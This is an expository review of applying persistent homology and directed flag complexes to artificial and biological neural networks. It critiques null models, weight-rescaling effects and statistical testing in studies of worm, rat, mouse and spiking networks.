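Persistent homology adds little to this. Each new connection either joins two separate pieces or completes a loop, and no loop is filled. In the network with widths 3, 4 and 2, eight connections join pieces and 12 complete loops. The full record is a list of the 20 weights, each marked as joining pieces or completing a loop. The eight joining connections form a maximum spanning tree, which is the set of connections with the greatest total weight that links all the neurons without making a loop.

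*Neural Persistence* (2018) introduced an early measure of this kind as a measure of a network's complexity. It summarises only the joining connections, separately for each pair of adjacent layers, and averages the results. The paper compared trained perceptrons with networks whose training had diverged and with random weight matrices, using 100 runs of each. *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence* (2023) later found that two important influences on the measure are the variance of the weights and how far the large weights are concentrated on a few neurons. Both are easy to compute without topology. A difference in neural persistence between trained and random networks may therefore mean only that training has increased the variance of the weights.

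Pérez-Fernández, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2021) used the directed flag complex itself in *Characterizing and Measuring the Similarity of Neural Networks with Persistent Homology*. They trained networks on five datasets: three of images, one of news articles and one for language identification. For each dataset they used 19 configurations, varying the width, number of layers, input order or number of classes, and trained each five times. They reversed the direction of every connection with a negative weight, divided all weights by the largest, and computed persistent homology up to dimension 3.

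Networks that differed only in starting weights and input order had very similar persistence diagrams, and the networks clustered by training dataset. Pérez-Fernández and colleagues concluded that the method abstracts away from specific weights and can compare networks by the functions they approximate.

This conclusion is doubtful because the graphs contain no triangles. They have no connections between non-adjacent layers, so there is nothing to find in dimensions 2 and 3. Reversing the negative connections cannot affect the result either, because direction matters to a directed flag complex only when there are triangles or reciprocal pairs. The result therefore depends essentially on the list of weight sizes described above. The datasets also required different architectures, with up to 46 outputs for the news networks, 10 for the image networks and 7 for the language networks. Differences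 in the number of neurons and connections could alone have separated some of the clusters.

The baselines do not rule this out. Pérez-Fernández and colleagues compared their distances with two matrix norms, which subtract one network's weights from another's position by position. These norms depend on the arbitrary numbering of hidden neurons, so separately trained networks look different even if they compute the same function. Comparing the sorted weights, ignoring which neurons they connect, would have been a harder test.

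Path homology does not reduce to simple counts in this way, even after thresholding. Chowdhury and colleagues trained a network with widths 4, 10 and 3 to classify iris flowers, from ten random starting points, and removed connections from weakest to strongest. The complete network has 3 × 9 × 2 = 54 holes in dimension 2. (The directed flag complex also has 54 holes, but in dimension 1; the match is a coincidence of these widths.) As connections disappeared, the path Betti number in dimension 2 fell gradually, while the one in dimension 1 rose and then fell. Chowdhury and colleagues called both patterns surprising and suggested that path homology could describe trained networks in particular detail.

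Later work makes the first feature less surprising. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Zhu and Chi show that the Betti number for full-length paths cannot rise when connections are removed. Removing a connection can destroy full-length cycles but cannot create any, and nothing fills these cycles, so no new holes can appear. They also computed the curve for networks of widths 4, 10, 10 and 10 with random weights drawn from two distributions. By the product formula, these networks start with 3 × 9 × 9 × 9 = 2,187 holes. Both curves fell without sudden jumps, so a gradual decline is not evidence of training.

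The bump in dimension 1 has a similar explanation. The number starts at zero, by the theorem, and ends at zero when no connections are left, so if it is ever positive, it must rise and fall. The height and position of the bump might still depend on what the network has learned, but Chowdhury and colleagues did not compare their curves with those of networks that were untrained or trained on another task.

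Sparse graphs limit the method further. Zhu and Chi prove that a neuron in a middle layer cannot belong to any full-length cycle if it has only one incoming or one outgoing connection. Deleting such neurons may leave others with only one connection on one side, so those neurons can be deleted too. At high thresholds this process can remove the whole graph, even if it had strong routes from input to output. A single chain of very strong connections adds nothing to the count, because path holes require alternatives at every layer.

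### Skip connections and the role of direction

Some architectures include skip connections, which jump over one or more layers and create directed triangles. Suppose every input in the network with widths 3, 4 and 2 also connects directly to both outputs. This adds six connections and 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 directed triangles, so the Euler characteristic becomes 9 − 26 + 24 = 7. The triangles fill every loop, so β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 6, the same number of two-dimensional holes as path homology gives without the skip connections. But these triangles come from the design, so every network with this design has the same ones.

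In such a network, a triangle survives thresholding only if three particular connections are all strong enough, so the Betti numbers can contain information that the numbers of connections and pieces do not. But direction still adds nothing to the directed flag complex, because of the property of acyclic graphs mentioned in the first section. That property has a short proof.

In an acyclic graph, any group of neurons in which every pair is connected has exactly one order in which each neuron connects to all later ones. Each pair is connected in only one direction, because connections both ways would form a cycle. At least one neuron in the group receives no connection from the others. If every neuron received one, a walk backwards along the arrows within the group would eventually revisit a neuron, because the group is finite, and the graph would contain a directed cycle. The neuron that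 receives no connection from the others must connect to all of them, so it comes first. Removing it and repeating the argument with the rest gives the full order. No other order works, because each arrow fixes which of its two neurons comes first.

Each undirected clique therefore corresponds to exactly one directed clique. When the neurons of every undirected clique are written in this order, its boundary has the same terms and signs as that of the directed clique. The two complexes therefore have the same Betti numbers and, because the argument applies at every threshold, the same Betti curves and persistent homology. Reversing arrows doesn't change any of these invariants as long as the graph stays acyclic.

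In *Topological Measurement of Deep Neural Networks Using Persistent Homology*, Watanabe and Yamana (2021) built undirected clique complexes from trained image classifiers, using estimates of how much neurons contribute to one another instead of raw weights. They found that the one-dimensional persistent homology reflected an excess of neurons and the difficulty of the problem. If all contributions run forwards through the network, a directed flag complex would have given the same results.

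Direction can still matter for other measurements on the same cliques. In the mouse cortex data from the previous section, many more distinct neurons appeared as sinks of large cliques than as sources, a difference that Betti numbers do not measure. In a layered network with skip connections, though, the source of a clique always lies in an earlier layer than its sink, so layer widths would strongly affect any such comparison.

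Recurrent networks, in which signals can return to neurons they have already passed through, contain the directed cycles and reciprocal pairs that make direction matter. *MCMC Sampling of Directed Flag Complexes with Fixed Undirected Graphs* (2023) points out that, with reciprocal connections, one undirected clique can contain several directed ones. Three neurons with connections both ways between every pair form one undirected triangle but six directed triangles, one for each order. The directed Euler characteristic is 3 − 6 + 6 = 3, and the undirected one is 1. But training doesn't change the wiring of a recurrent layer in which every neuron connects to every other, so the analysis again has to use the weights or the activity.

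Even when a graph has cycles, its directed flag complex keeps only part of the information in the arrows. Caputi and Riihimäki note that the arrows' directions determine which cliques enter the complex, but the homology is the ordinary homology of the resulting shape. They give the example of two pentagons that have different arrow directions but the same Betti numbers.

### Weights do not determine what a network computes

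Using the weights also causes problems for both theories. One is that ReLU neurons can be rescaled, as described in the first section. Multiplying a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and its outgoing weights by 1/10 leaves the network's function unchanged.

The thresholded graph, however, can change completely. In the earlier diamond example, a is now the input, b and c are hidden ReLU neurons, d is the output, and the graph keeps connections with strength at least 0.4. The table shows the effect of rescaling b by a factor of 10, and of then dividing all the weights by the largest, as both neural persistence and the method of Pérez-Fernández and colleagues do.

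| | Original | After rescaling b | After rescaling b and dividing by the largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| a → b | 0.8 | 8 | 1 |
| b → d | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| a → c | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0625 |
| c → d | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0625 |
| β₀ at threshold 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| β₁ at threshold 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Rescaling removes b → d from the graph and breaks the loop. Dividing by the largest weight removes more connections, because one large weight pushes those of the other hidden neuron below the threshold too. Without the rescaling, the division would have left all four connections in place. Using ranks instead of absolute thresholds doesn't solve the problem either, since b → d drops from joint first to last.

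One can partly remedy this by rescaling every hidden neuron before building the graph, so that its incoming weights have a fixed total size, and scaling its outgoing weights to compensate. Networks that differ only by this kind of rescaling then give the same graph, but other differences between the weights and the function remain.

The simplest of these involves a single neuron with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Both weights are 1, and the neuron fires when x₁ + x₂ + b is at least zero. With bias b = −1.5, it fires only if both inputs are 1, which is the logical function AND. With b = −0.5, it fires if at least one input is 1, which is OR. In both cases the graph of weights has three nodes and two connections of strength 1, so every invariant is the same at every weight threshold.

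The graph could also include the bias. Pérez-Fernández and colleagues represent each bias as an extra point connected to its neuron, although they remark that these connections do not change the Betti numbers of the whole graph. In a filtration, the extra point would join the rest at a threshold that depends on the size of the bias, which would separate AND from OR. It would not separate OR from its opposite, a neuron with weights −1 and −1 and bias 0.5 that fires only when both inputs are 0. The two neurons' weights and biases have the same sizes, and reversing the arrows of negative connections leaves every Betti number unchanged.

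The neurons' activity does differ. Over the four possible inputs, the AND neuron fires once, the OR neuron three times, and the neuron for the opposite of OR once, on a different input from AND. An activity graph can reflect such differences, and its connections need not follow the wiring. Some researchers build one from transfer entropy, a measure of how much one neuron's past activity helps predict another's. Bleher builds one from ablation, suppressing some neurons and recording which others change. In the graphs of his hand-built networks, at most half of the connections match direct connections in the network, and some pairs of neurons are connected in both directions even though the network is feedforward.

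## Which random networks should the counts be compared with?

A count of 100,000 directed triangles is hard to interpret on its own, because it depends strongly on how many neurons and connections the network has. Researchers therefore build random networks that share some properties with the observed one, and count the cliques in those too. If the observed network has more cliques than the random ones, the shared properties cannot fully explain its count. The excess does not identify the cause, so the conclusion depends on which properties the random networks preserve.

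### How density affects the counts

Chaplin proves the formula behind the expected clique counts given earlier for a uniform random network, in which each possible connection is present independently with probability p. Among N neurons there are N(N − 1)…(N − n) ordered lists of n + 1 different neurons, and each list is a directed clique if all n(n + 1)/2 of its forward connections are present. The expected number of cliques of dimension n is therefore

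N(N − 1)…(N − n) × p^(n(n+1)/2) ≈ N^(n+1) × p^(n(n+1)/2).

The approximation is close when N is much larger than n. For triangles in a random network as large and dense as the rat cortex model, it gives (31,000 × 0.008)³ = 248³ ≈ 15 million, the figure used in the earlier comparison.

The exponent of p grows quickly with dimension, so a small difference in density has a large effect on the number of the biggest cliques. A network with 10% more connections has about 1.33 (1.1³) times as many triangles. A clique of eight neurons contains 28 connections, so the expected number of these cliques rises by a factor of about 14 (1.1²⁸). If two trained networks have the same number of neurons, but a weight threshold leaves one with 10% more connections, that difference would be enough to explain a fourteenfold difference in eight-neuron cliques. Keeping the same number of strongest connections in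 each network, rather than using the same threshold, avoids this problem.

The number of neurons also matters. If a network doubles in size and each neuron still has the same average number of connections, p halves. The expected number of triangles then stays the same, while the expected number of four-neuron cliques falls to a quarter.

Betti numbers depend less regularly on density, since adding connections can raise or lower them. Chaplin proves that in large uniform random networks, the expected βₙ is close to the expected number of n-dimensional cliques when p is well above N^(−1/n) and well below N^(−1/(n+1)). In that range, there are too few (n+1)-dimensional cliques to fill most of the cycles. For β₁, the range runs from 1/N to 1/√N, and at densities well above N^(−1/4), β₁ is almost certainly zero.

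The direction of connections affects the counts even when density is fixed. *Directed Cycles as Higher-Order Units of Information Processing in Complex Networks* (2025) uses a random model in which the neurons are numbered and each connection points from the lower number to the higher with probability q. At q = 0.5 the directions are random, and at q = 1 the network is acyclic. Every all-to-all group in an acyclic network is a directed clique, so there are about 1.3 times as many three-neuron directed cliques at q = 1 as at q = 0.5, and about 6,700 times as many eight-neuron ones. A feedforward network with random skip connections could exceed the uniform null model by a similar factor without having learned anything.

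Reciprocal connections can also inflate the counts. If all 28 pairs in a group of eight neurons are connected in both directions, the group contains 8! = 40,320 directed cliques, one for each ordering of the neurons. Making one of those pairs one-way halves the number. *Linear extensions and directed clique counts via modular partitions* (2026) studies this effect by adding reciprocal connections to a single directed clique.

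### Null models from loose to strict

| Null model | What it preserves | What it controls for |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | Number of neurons and overall density | Density |
| Distance-dependent | Density of connections at each distance | The tendency of nearby neurons to connect |
| Configuration model | Each neuron's numbers of incoming and outgoing connections | Highly connected neurons |
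| Unger and Krebs's sampler | The undirected graph and, approximately, the clique counts | The effect of clique counts on Betti numbers |

Brain networks exceed the uniform model's counts so easily that the comparison is of limited use. The distance-dependent model is a better control for tissue, because short connections alone tend to produce cliques. If a is near b and b is near c, then a is also fairly near c, so all three are likely to connect. For this control, Egas Santander and colleagues sorted pairs of neurons by the distance between their cell bodies, measured the share of pairs connected at each distance and fitted an exponential curve. In the mouse tissue, the fitted probability starts at 6.7% and halves about every 59 micrometres. In the rat model, it starts at 11.1% and halves about every 98 micrometres. They did not use this control for the worm or the fly larva, where the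 distance between cell bodies may not be the most important factor.

The configuration model controls for a different effect, the large numbers of cliques that a few neurons with very many connections can create. A simple way to build it is to list the source and target of every connection and shuffle the two lists independently. Each neuron appears in each list as often as before, so it keeps its numbers of outgoing and incoming connections. Some of the new connections run from a neuron to itself or duplicate another connection, and Egas Santander and colleagues deleted these.

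Deleting duplicate connections and self-connections makes the control slightly sparser than the original network. It removed about 1% of connections for the fly, mouse and rat networks, but about 5% for the worm. In a uniform random network, losing 5% of the connections would reduce the expected number of eight-neuron cliques to 0.95²⁸, or about 24%, of its former value. Part of the worm's excess in the highest dimension could therefore come from the way the control was built. An alternative is to swap the targets of two connections at a time and reject any swap that creates a duplicate or a self-connection, which preserves each neuron's number of incoming and outgoing connections exactly.

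Whether the distance-dependent model or the configuration model is the stricter control depends on the network. Reimann and colleagues compared the clique counts in their cortex model of 4.2 million neurons with those in four kinds of random network. For local connections, the control with the closest counts preserved how connection probability falls with distance for each pair of cell types. For the longer connections into neighbouring regions, the configuration model came closest, because a few neurons there have very many connections. It still had far fewer cliques than the longer-range network.

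### Random networks with the same clique counts

A network with many cliques can have more holes. The uniform random networks in the early brain studies had almost no large cliques, so they could not have had holes of high dimension. Florian Unger and Jonathan Krebs addressed this in *MCMC Sampling of Directed Flag Complexes with Fixed Undirected Graphs* by asking what Betti numbers to expect in a random network with as many cliques as the real one.

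Unger and Krebs create random networks for comparison by starting from the real network and changing it gradually. Drawing uniform random networks and keeping those with enough cliques would not work, because real brain networks lie hundreds of standard deviations from the average. Their method preserves which pairs of neurons are connected and the total number of one-way connections, and keeps the clique count in each dimension within 1% of the original. Only the directions of connections and the positions of reciprocal pairs can change.

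1. Choose one of four moves at random. The first reverses a one-way connection (probability 10%). The second makes a reciprocal pair one-way and a one-way pair reciprocal (10%). The third takes a group of neurons that are all joined to one another and permutes them, which rearranges the directions inside the group (60%). The fourth exchanges the internal connections of two such groups of equal size (20%).
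2. Apply the move and recount the cliques near the changed connections. Cliques elsewhere cannot have changed.
3. If a clique count leaves a permitted range, undo the move and count the old network again as the result of this step. The range is wider than the final 1% tolerance, so that the process is less likely to get stuck.
4. Save the network after every 2E log₂E steps, where E is the number of connections.
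5. At the end, discard the saved networks whose clique counts miss the original by more than 1%.

Every move is as likely as its reverse, so a long enough run visits all the networks it can reach equally often. The run must count the old network again after a rejected move, or networks near the limits of the permitted range would appear too rarely.

Unger and Krebs checked in two ways that the saved networks were far enough apart to be nearly independent. They first counted the connections that differed between an earlier and a later network. For the worm *C. elegans*, this number levelled off after roughly 50,000 steps. They then labelled each network according to whether its clique count in a given dimension was above or below the median, and used a chi-squared test to see whether one label helped to predict the next. The labels were dependent at spacings below 40,000 steps for the worm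 and below 6 million steps for layers 1 to 3 of the rat model. Both results support the spacing in step 4, which is about 49,000 steps for the worm. But Unger and Krebs have no proof that the process can reach every permitted network, so their results strictly apply only to the networks it can reach.

The worm's network has 279 neurons and 2,194 connections. Eight days of computation on 32 processor cores produced 2,408 random networks within the tolerance. Layers 1 to 4 of the rat model have 12,519 neurons and 1.4 million connections, and 24 days of computation produced 407 such networks.

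| | Worm | Random networks, mean (standard deviation) | Rat model | Random networks, mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β₁ | 183 | 217 (6.6) | 13,748 | 16,300 (176) |
| β₂ | 249 | 283 (15) | 2,689,400 | 2,672,650 (12,611) |
| β₃ | 134 | 201 (22) | 41,990 | 119,456 (13,715) |
| β₄ | 105 | 134 (27) | 70 | 460 (132) |
| β₅ | 63 | 92 (21) | 0 | 2 (2) |
| β₆ | 19 | 9.8 (6.6) | | |
| β₇ | 5 | 1.3 (1.4) | | |

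In the usual comparison, with uniform random networks, the worm has more holes in all the higher dimensions. But compared with networks that have similar clique counts, it has fewer holes in dimensions 1 to 5 and more only in dimensions 6 and 7. The rat model has fewer in every dimension except 2. Unger and Krebs suggest this is because most of its connections run in the same overall direction through the cortical layers.

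The 1% tolerance may have affected the rat results. This can be checked with the Euler characteristic, which links the Betti numbers to the clique counts. The Betti numbers in the table, with β₀ = 3, give an Euler characteristic of about 2,634,000 for the rat model and an average of 2,537,000 for the random networks. The difference of about 96,000 is almost the largest that the tolerance allows, so the random networks must have had nearly 1% fewer triangles and nearly 1% more four-neuron cliques than the rat model. This could explain some of the gap in β₃, although the random networks had about 77,000 extra holes and only about 28,000 extra four-neuron cliques.

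The sampler leaves some explanations untested. It never changes which neurons are connected, so it can only show whether the directions of the connections are unusual. It also does not preserve each neuron's numbers of incoming and outgoing connections, and Unger and Krebs acknowledge that a null model preserving them might give different results.

Egas Santander and colleagues used two quicker controls that also keep the undirected graph. For the first, they numbered the neurons, pointed every connection from the lower number to the higher, and then added the original number of reciprocal connections at random. For the second, they changed only the positions of the reciprocal connections. Both controls had clique counts close to the original. In the real networks, connections in larger cliques were more often reciprocal than those in smaller cliques, while in both controls they were less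 often so. The position of reciprocal connections is therefore not random, even after allowing for most of the clique structure.

A null model that changed both the directions and the undirected graph while preserving the clique counts would be more general, but Egas Santander and colleagues describe constructing such networks as an unsolved mathematical problem. Smith, Hacker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-order rich clubs and configuration models on general directed hypergraphs*, instead use hypergraphs, in which each group of neurons is a separate object that need not follow from the connections. Randomising cliques as separate objects is easier, but Unger and Krebs warn that the result is usually far from a directed flag complex. The rearranged cliques bring new connections, which complete further, unintended cliques.

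### An ordinary cause for extra cliques

Reimann, Egas Santander and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial continuity of neurons explains non-random network architecture*, give a simpler explanation than learning or design for an excess over the distance-dependent and configuration models. The axons of a class of neurons together spread in all directions. Each axon reaches only part of that space, and because it is continuous, the places it reaches are next to one another. If neuron A connects to neuron B, A's axon must pass close to B, so A is also more likely to connect to B's neighbours. Null models that choose each connection independently leave out this effect.

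They tested the idea in the MICrONS mouse tissue, using 1,680 neurons whose axons people had checked. A neuron was more likely to connect to a target if it also connected to the target's nearest neighbour, and the effect was significant at distances of up to 800 micrometres. The distance-dependent control showed no such effect. The configuration model showed a weaker one that was fairly even across space, whereas the effect in the tissue depended strongly on location.

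Reimann and colleagues then built a random network model based on this mechanism. It first links nearby neurons at random to form a scaffold, which also accounts for cell type, cortical depth and whether a connection runs upwards or downwards. Starting from one neuron, the model selects a few of that neuron's neighbours in the scaffold, then a few of their neighbours, and so on until a step selects no new neurons. It then connects the starting neuron directly to every neuron reached, and repeats the process for all the other neurons.

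After fitting, the model matched the clique counts in layers 4 and 5 of the mouse tissue almost perfectly, along with the distribution of connections per neuron and the decline of connections with distance. This comparison leaves almost no excess cliques for learning to explain. The fitting makes the match less impressive, but the model also matched layers 2 and 3 reasonably well when Reimann and colleagues kept the two main scaffold parameters from the earlier fit.

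They still think learning probably strengthens the pattern. In their 2024 study of the same tissue, Reimann and colleagues found more cliques above dimension 4 than in a cortex model with connections based on the shapes of individual neurons. That comparison is imperfect because the model represents a young rat's touch-processing cortex and the tissue comes from a mouse's visual cortex. The 2026 model's good fit also applies only to clique counts, and the sampler's results show that networks with nearly the same clique counts can have quite different Betti numbers.

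### Controls for artificial networks

Training makes the connections in an artificial neural network depend on one another. In a standard layer, the weight change from a single training example is proportional to the sending neuron's activity multiplied by the receiving neuron's error signal. A very active sending neuron therefore tends to get large changes in many of its outgoing weights. This happens whatever the network is learning, so comparing the counts with those from a null model that chooses weights independently would be too weak a test.

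The random controls used for brains also need to be adapted for layered networks. A uniform random network can have connections within a layer or back towards the input, which the architecture rules out. *Directed Cycles as Higher-Order Units* includes a better starting point, a random network with connections only between successive layers. If the trained network has skip connections, its control needs a separate connection density for each pair of layers.

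Unger and Krebs's sampler is no use for a feedforward network, which has no reciprocal connections and whose all-to-all groups are already directed cliques. A random version with exactly the same number of triangles could not contain a 3-cycle, because every 3-cycle would replace a triangle. Its all-to-all groups would then all be directed cliques too, so it would have the same Betti numbers as the original. The 1% tolerance would allow only slight differences.

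The controls below are more useful for artificial networks. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples.

| Control | What stays the same | What a difference would show |
|---|---|---|
| Random initialisation | Architecture and the way of choosing starting weights | Training changed the invariant |
| Training on shuffled labels | Architecture, inputs and training method | The relation between inputs and labels matters |
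| Weights shuffled within layers | The set of weights in each layer | The arrangement of weights matters, as well as their sizes |
| Rewiring between layers | Each neuron's number of connections to and from every other layer | The pattern is more than the effect of highly connected neurons |
| Repeated seeds | Architecture, data and training method | The difference is larger than ordinary variation between runs |

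A randomly initialised network is the weakest control, because training usually changes the spread of the weights, which can change a Betti curve even if the network learns nothing useful. A network trained on shuffled labels is a stricter control. It sees the same inputs, but the labels are randomly reassigned among them, so there is no general rule to learn. A large enough network can still memorise these labels, and its weights may grow at least as much as in normal training. Researchers should therefore compare it with the normally trained network at a similar training error as well as after the same number of steps.

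Shuffling the weights within each layer keeps their distribution exactly the same but breaks up any concentration of large weights on a few neurons. Rewiring preserves that concentration, at least in a thresholded graph. It replaces two connections between the same pair of layers, u → x and v → y, with u → y and v → x, unless one of the new connections already exists. In a layered network without skip connections, neither procedure changes the number of neurons or connections, so β₁ can change only if the number of connected components changes.

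Activity graphs need their own control, because selecting active connections independently gives far too few large cliques, as it did for the rat simulations. A better control keeps the wiring and randomises which neurons are active. If the graph instead represents correlations, shuffling each neuron's activity independently across inputs shows how many connections and cliques arise by chance.

To support a claim about learning, an invariant should differ between networks trained on real labels and networks trained on shuffled labels, and the difference should hold across repeated seeds. A comparison with randomly initialised networks alone can only show that training had some effect.

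A claim about the algorithm requires comparing networks that solve the same task equally well by different methods, with the same architecture and similar densities and weight distributions. Each method also needs several seeds. A network with shuffled or rewired weights usually can't do the task at all, so a difference in counts may only reflect whether a network works.

### How many controls and how many tests

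Suppose that a researcher has K random networks and one observed network. If the observed network were just another sample from the null model, it would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all K + 1. This gives the permutation p-value

p = (1 + number of random networks with a value at least as high) / (K + 1).

With 24 controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/25, or 0.04, however extreme the observed network is. Reaching 0.01 requires at least 99 controls, each needing the same calculation as the original network. *Fast Directed q-Analysis for Brain Graphs* (Windisch and Unger, 2025) describes a program that measures how directed cliques link up. It cut one calculation on the rat cortex model from more than 48 hours to 36 seconds, which makes comparisons with many random networks practical.

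Much smaller p-values appear in the literature because researchers use other tests. Egas Santander and colleagues compared each clique count with only ten random networks and reported p-values below 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. A permutation test with ten controls cannot give a p-value below 1/11, or about 0.09. They instead used a t-test, which checks whether the average of the null model differs from the observed value. With enough controls, this test can give a tiny p-value even if the observed network is quite typical of the null model. For example, if the observed value is half a standard deviation above the average, 100 controls give a p-value of around one in a million, although about 31% of the random networks would have a higher value if the values follow a bell curve. Real brain networks have so many more cliques than the random networks that the conclusion is probably safe, but the test could mislead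 when the effect is small.

To compare two groups of trained networks, one can reassign the group labels at random and recalculate the difference between the groups. With five networks in each group there are 252 ways to assign the labels, so the smallest one-sided p-value is 1/252, or about 0.004. With three in each group, the smallest is 1/20. Measuring the same networks at more thresholds or on more inputs does not lower this minimum, because it adds no independent training runs.

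Testing many dimensions and thresholds makes false positives more likely. Five dimensions and 20 thresholds make 100 tests, and about five would give p-values below 0.05 by chance if there were no real differences. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. Reimann and colleagues used it in the spatial-continuity study, dividing 0.01 by the number of distance or location bins. With 100 tests at an overall level of 0.05, each test needs a p-value of 0.0005 or less, which requires at least 1,999 controls.

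Correcting for multiple comparisons changes which of the worm results are significant. If the values for the random networks roughly follow a bell curve, a Bonferroni correction for the seven Betti numbers requires a difference of about 2.7 standard deviations. The worm's shortages in β₁ (5.2) and β₃ (3.0) meet that threshold, but its shortage in β₂ (2.3) and excess in β₇ (2.6) do not.

The Bonferroni correction is often too strict here, because neighbouring thresholds give nearly the same graph and large cliques contain many smaller ones. A better method is to measure how many standard deviations each Betti number is from its average over all the networks, including the observed one, and keep only each network's largest deviation. Ranking the networks by that number gives one p-value that covers every dimension and threshold, and 99 controls are enough for it to reach 0.01.

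## Can the invariants tell which task or algorithm a network is running?

In *Time Series Analysis of Spiking Neural Systems via Transfer Entropy* (2025), Peek, Pritam and colleagues ran the fullest test so far of directed persistent homology on trained networks. They used spiking networks, whose neurons send brief pulses (spikes) instead of continuous values. At each time step, a neuron's internal potential shrinks by a fixed factor and then changes according to the weighted incoming spikes. If the potential passes 1, the neuron fires. The networks are recurrent, so direction can affect the Betti numbers. Peek and colleagues built their graphs from the timing of the spikes, not from the weights, so these are activity graphs.

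### From spikes to the area under a Betti curve

The strength of each connection is its transfer entropy, which measures how much one neuron's past helps to predict another neuron's next state. Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer*, proposed it as an alternative to mutual information, which measures how much two signals have in common. Mutual information has no direction, and even its time-delayed version cannot separate an exchange of information from a shared history or a shared input. The transfer entropy from neuron X to neuron Y is

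T(X → Y) = Σ p(y′, y, x) log [p(y′ | y, x) / p(y′ | y)].

Here y′ is Y's next state, y is Y's recent past, x is X's recent past, and the sum runs over all their combinations. The fraction compares a prediction of y′ from both pasts with a prediction from Y's past alone. Suppose X fires at random with probability one half at each step, and Y copies X one step later. Y's past doesn't help predict its next state, but X's last state determines it, so T(X → Y) is 1 bit. T(Y → X) is 0 because Y's past doesn't help predict X.

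The procedure has five steps.

1. Record the spikes of every neuron as a string of zeros and ones.
2. Compute the transfer entropy for every ordered pair of neurons, estimating the probabilities by counting how often each combination occurs.
3. For each pair, keep only the stronger of the two directions.
4. Add connections from strongest to weakest, building a directed flag complex at each threshold.
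5. Compute the Betti curve in each dimension and take the area under it.

The third step removes every reciprocal pair, so only 3-cycles can make the directed complex differ from the undirected one. An undirected analysis of the same values would show how much the 3-cycles matter, but Peek and colleagues did not include one.

### Logic gates and noisy digits

The first network has 64 neurons and computes the AND, OR or XOR of two bits, where XOR is 1 if exactly one bit is 1. It has five inputs, two for the bits and three to select the function. An input of 1 produces a spike with probability 0.5 at each step, and an input of 0 with probability 0.02. After training the network, Peek and colleagues froze its weights and ran it on 4,096 random test inputs for 20 milliseconds each. They built a separate graph for each run and computed Betti curves in dimensions 0 to 7.

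The curves for β₀ were nearly the same for the three functions. From dimension 2 upwards, the area under the curve was larger on average for XOR than for AND and OR, and it varied more between runs. In dimensions 4 and 7, the average curve for XOR was higher than the other two over a wide range of thresholds. Peek and colleagues attribute this to the greater complexity of XOR, which a single linear threshold unit cannot compute. They describe no clear difference between AND and OR.

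Two further experiments used 64-neuron networks that classify 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. In the first, Peek and colleagues flipped randomly chosen pixels at nine noise levels, ranging from 0 to 200 pixels. Most of each image is black, so flipping tends to add white pixels and therefore input spikes. In the second, they moved between 0 and 40 white pixels to random black positions, which keeps the number of white pixels fixed. Each experiment used a single network trained on all nine levels, and each image lasted 100 milliseconds.

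Both kinds of noise gave the same pattern as the logic gates. The β₀ curves were similar at all noise levels, while the average area in higher dimensions grew with the noise, most clearly in dimensions 4 and 7. This also happened when the number of white pixels was fixed, so the amount of input can't be the whole explanation. Peek and colleagues infer that the invariants vary with perceptual difficulty, but they give no classification accuracies to show how much harder the noisier images were for the network.

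### Mouse recordings

Peek and colleagues applied the same method to 153 trials from one mouse, using 256 probable neurons recorded through a single probe. The mouse saw a pattern on its left or right, turned a wheel to report the side, and then received feedback, with a sound and a reward for a correct choice. Peek and colleagues measured the area in overlapping 100-millisecond windows and compared each part of the trial with the period before the stimulus. The table gives the ratio of each part's area to the area in that period, and Cohen's d, the difference in means divided by the typical standard deviation.

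| Dimension | Ratio after stimulus | Ratio during feedback | Cohen's d during feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 17.7 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 20.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 11.1 | 3.0 |

These effects are very large, since 0.8 standard deviations usually counts as large. Dimension 1 gave the clearest signal. The ratio in dimension 2 is even higher, but its baseline is close to zero, and the area rose by only 0.04, compared with 10.3 in dimension 1.

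They also grouped the trials by the pattern's contrast and concluded that the response grows with contrast. This holds between the stimulus and the feedback, where the ratio in dimension 1 rises from 2.8 at the lowest contrast to 4.4, 5.1 and 6.8. It doesn't hold during feedback, where the four ratios are 17.8, 18.6, 17.1 and 18.2.

### Why the area might change

The area under a Betti curve depends on the scale of the connection strengths. If every transfer entropy is c times as large, each hole appears and disappears at c times its old threshold. The new Betti curve at threshold t equals the old curve at t/c, so

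∫ β(t/c) dt = c ∫ β(u) du.

In the first section's four-neuron example, the loop appears at 0.6 and disappears at 0.3, which gives an area of 0.3. Doubling all the strengths makes the loop last from 1.2 to 0.6 and raises the area to 0.6, although the connections enter in the same order and form the same complexes. Stronger coupling alone can therefore raise the area. Peek and colleagues reverse the sign of the transfer entropies so that strong connections enter first, but do not normalise the values. A filtration by rank, which adds the same number of connections at each step in every graph, would remove this effect.

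A common factor can't explain all the results, because it would multiply the area by the same amount in every dimension. The mouse data show very different ratios, and the β₀ curves for the logic gates hardly changed. A change in the number of active neurons is a better candidate. A neuron that never fires has zero transfer entropy in both directions, so it belongs to no cliques of two or more neurons. If 33 of the 64 neurons are active instead of 30, there are about 2.4 times as many possible groups of eight. A small rise in the number of active neurons could therefore leave β₀ almost unchanged and still have a large effect in dimension 7.

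Fixing the number of white pixels does not rule this out, because it only controls the spikes that enter the network. The graphs come from the 64 neurons inside it, which may fire more often for a scattered pattern than for a clean digit. For the mouse, Peek and colleagues acknowledge that the area can rise with the amount of spiking. They argue that the value of their method lies in the pattern across dimensions. But a change in activity can also affect dimensions differently, as the clique count shows, so the comparison needs runs with similar firing rates or a null model that preserves them.

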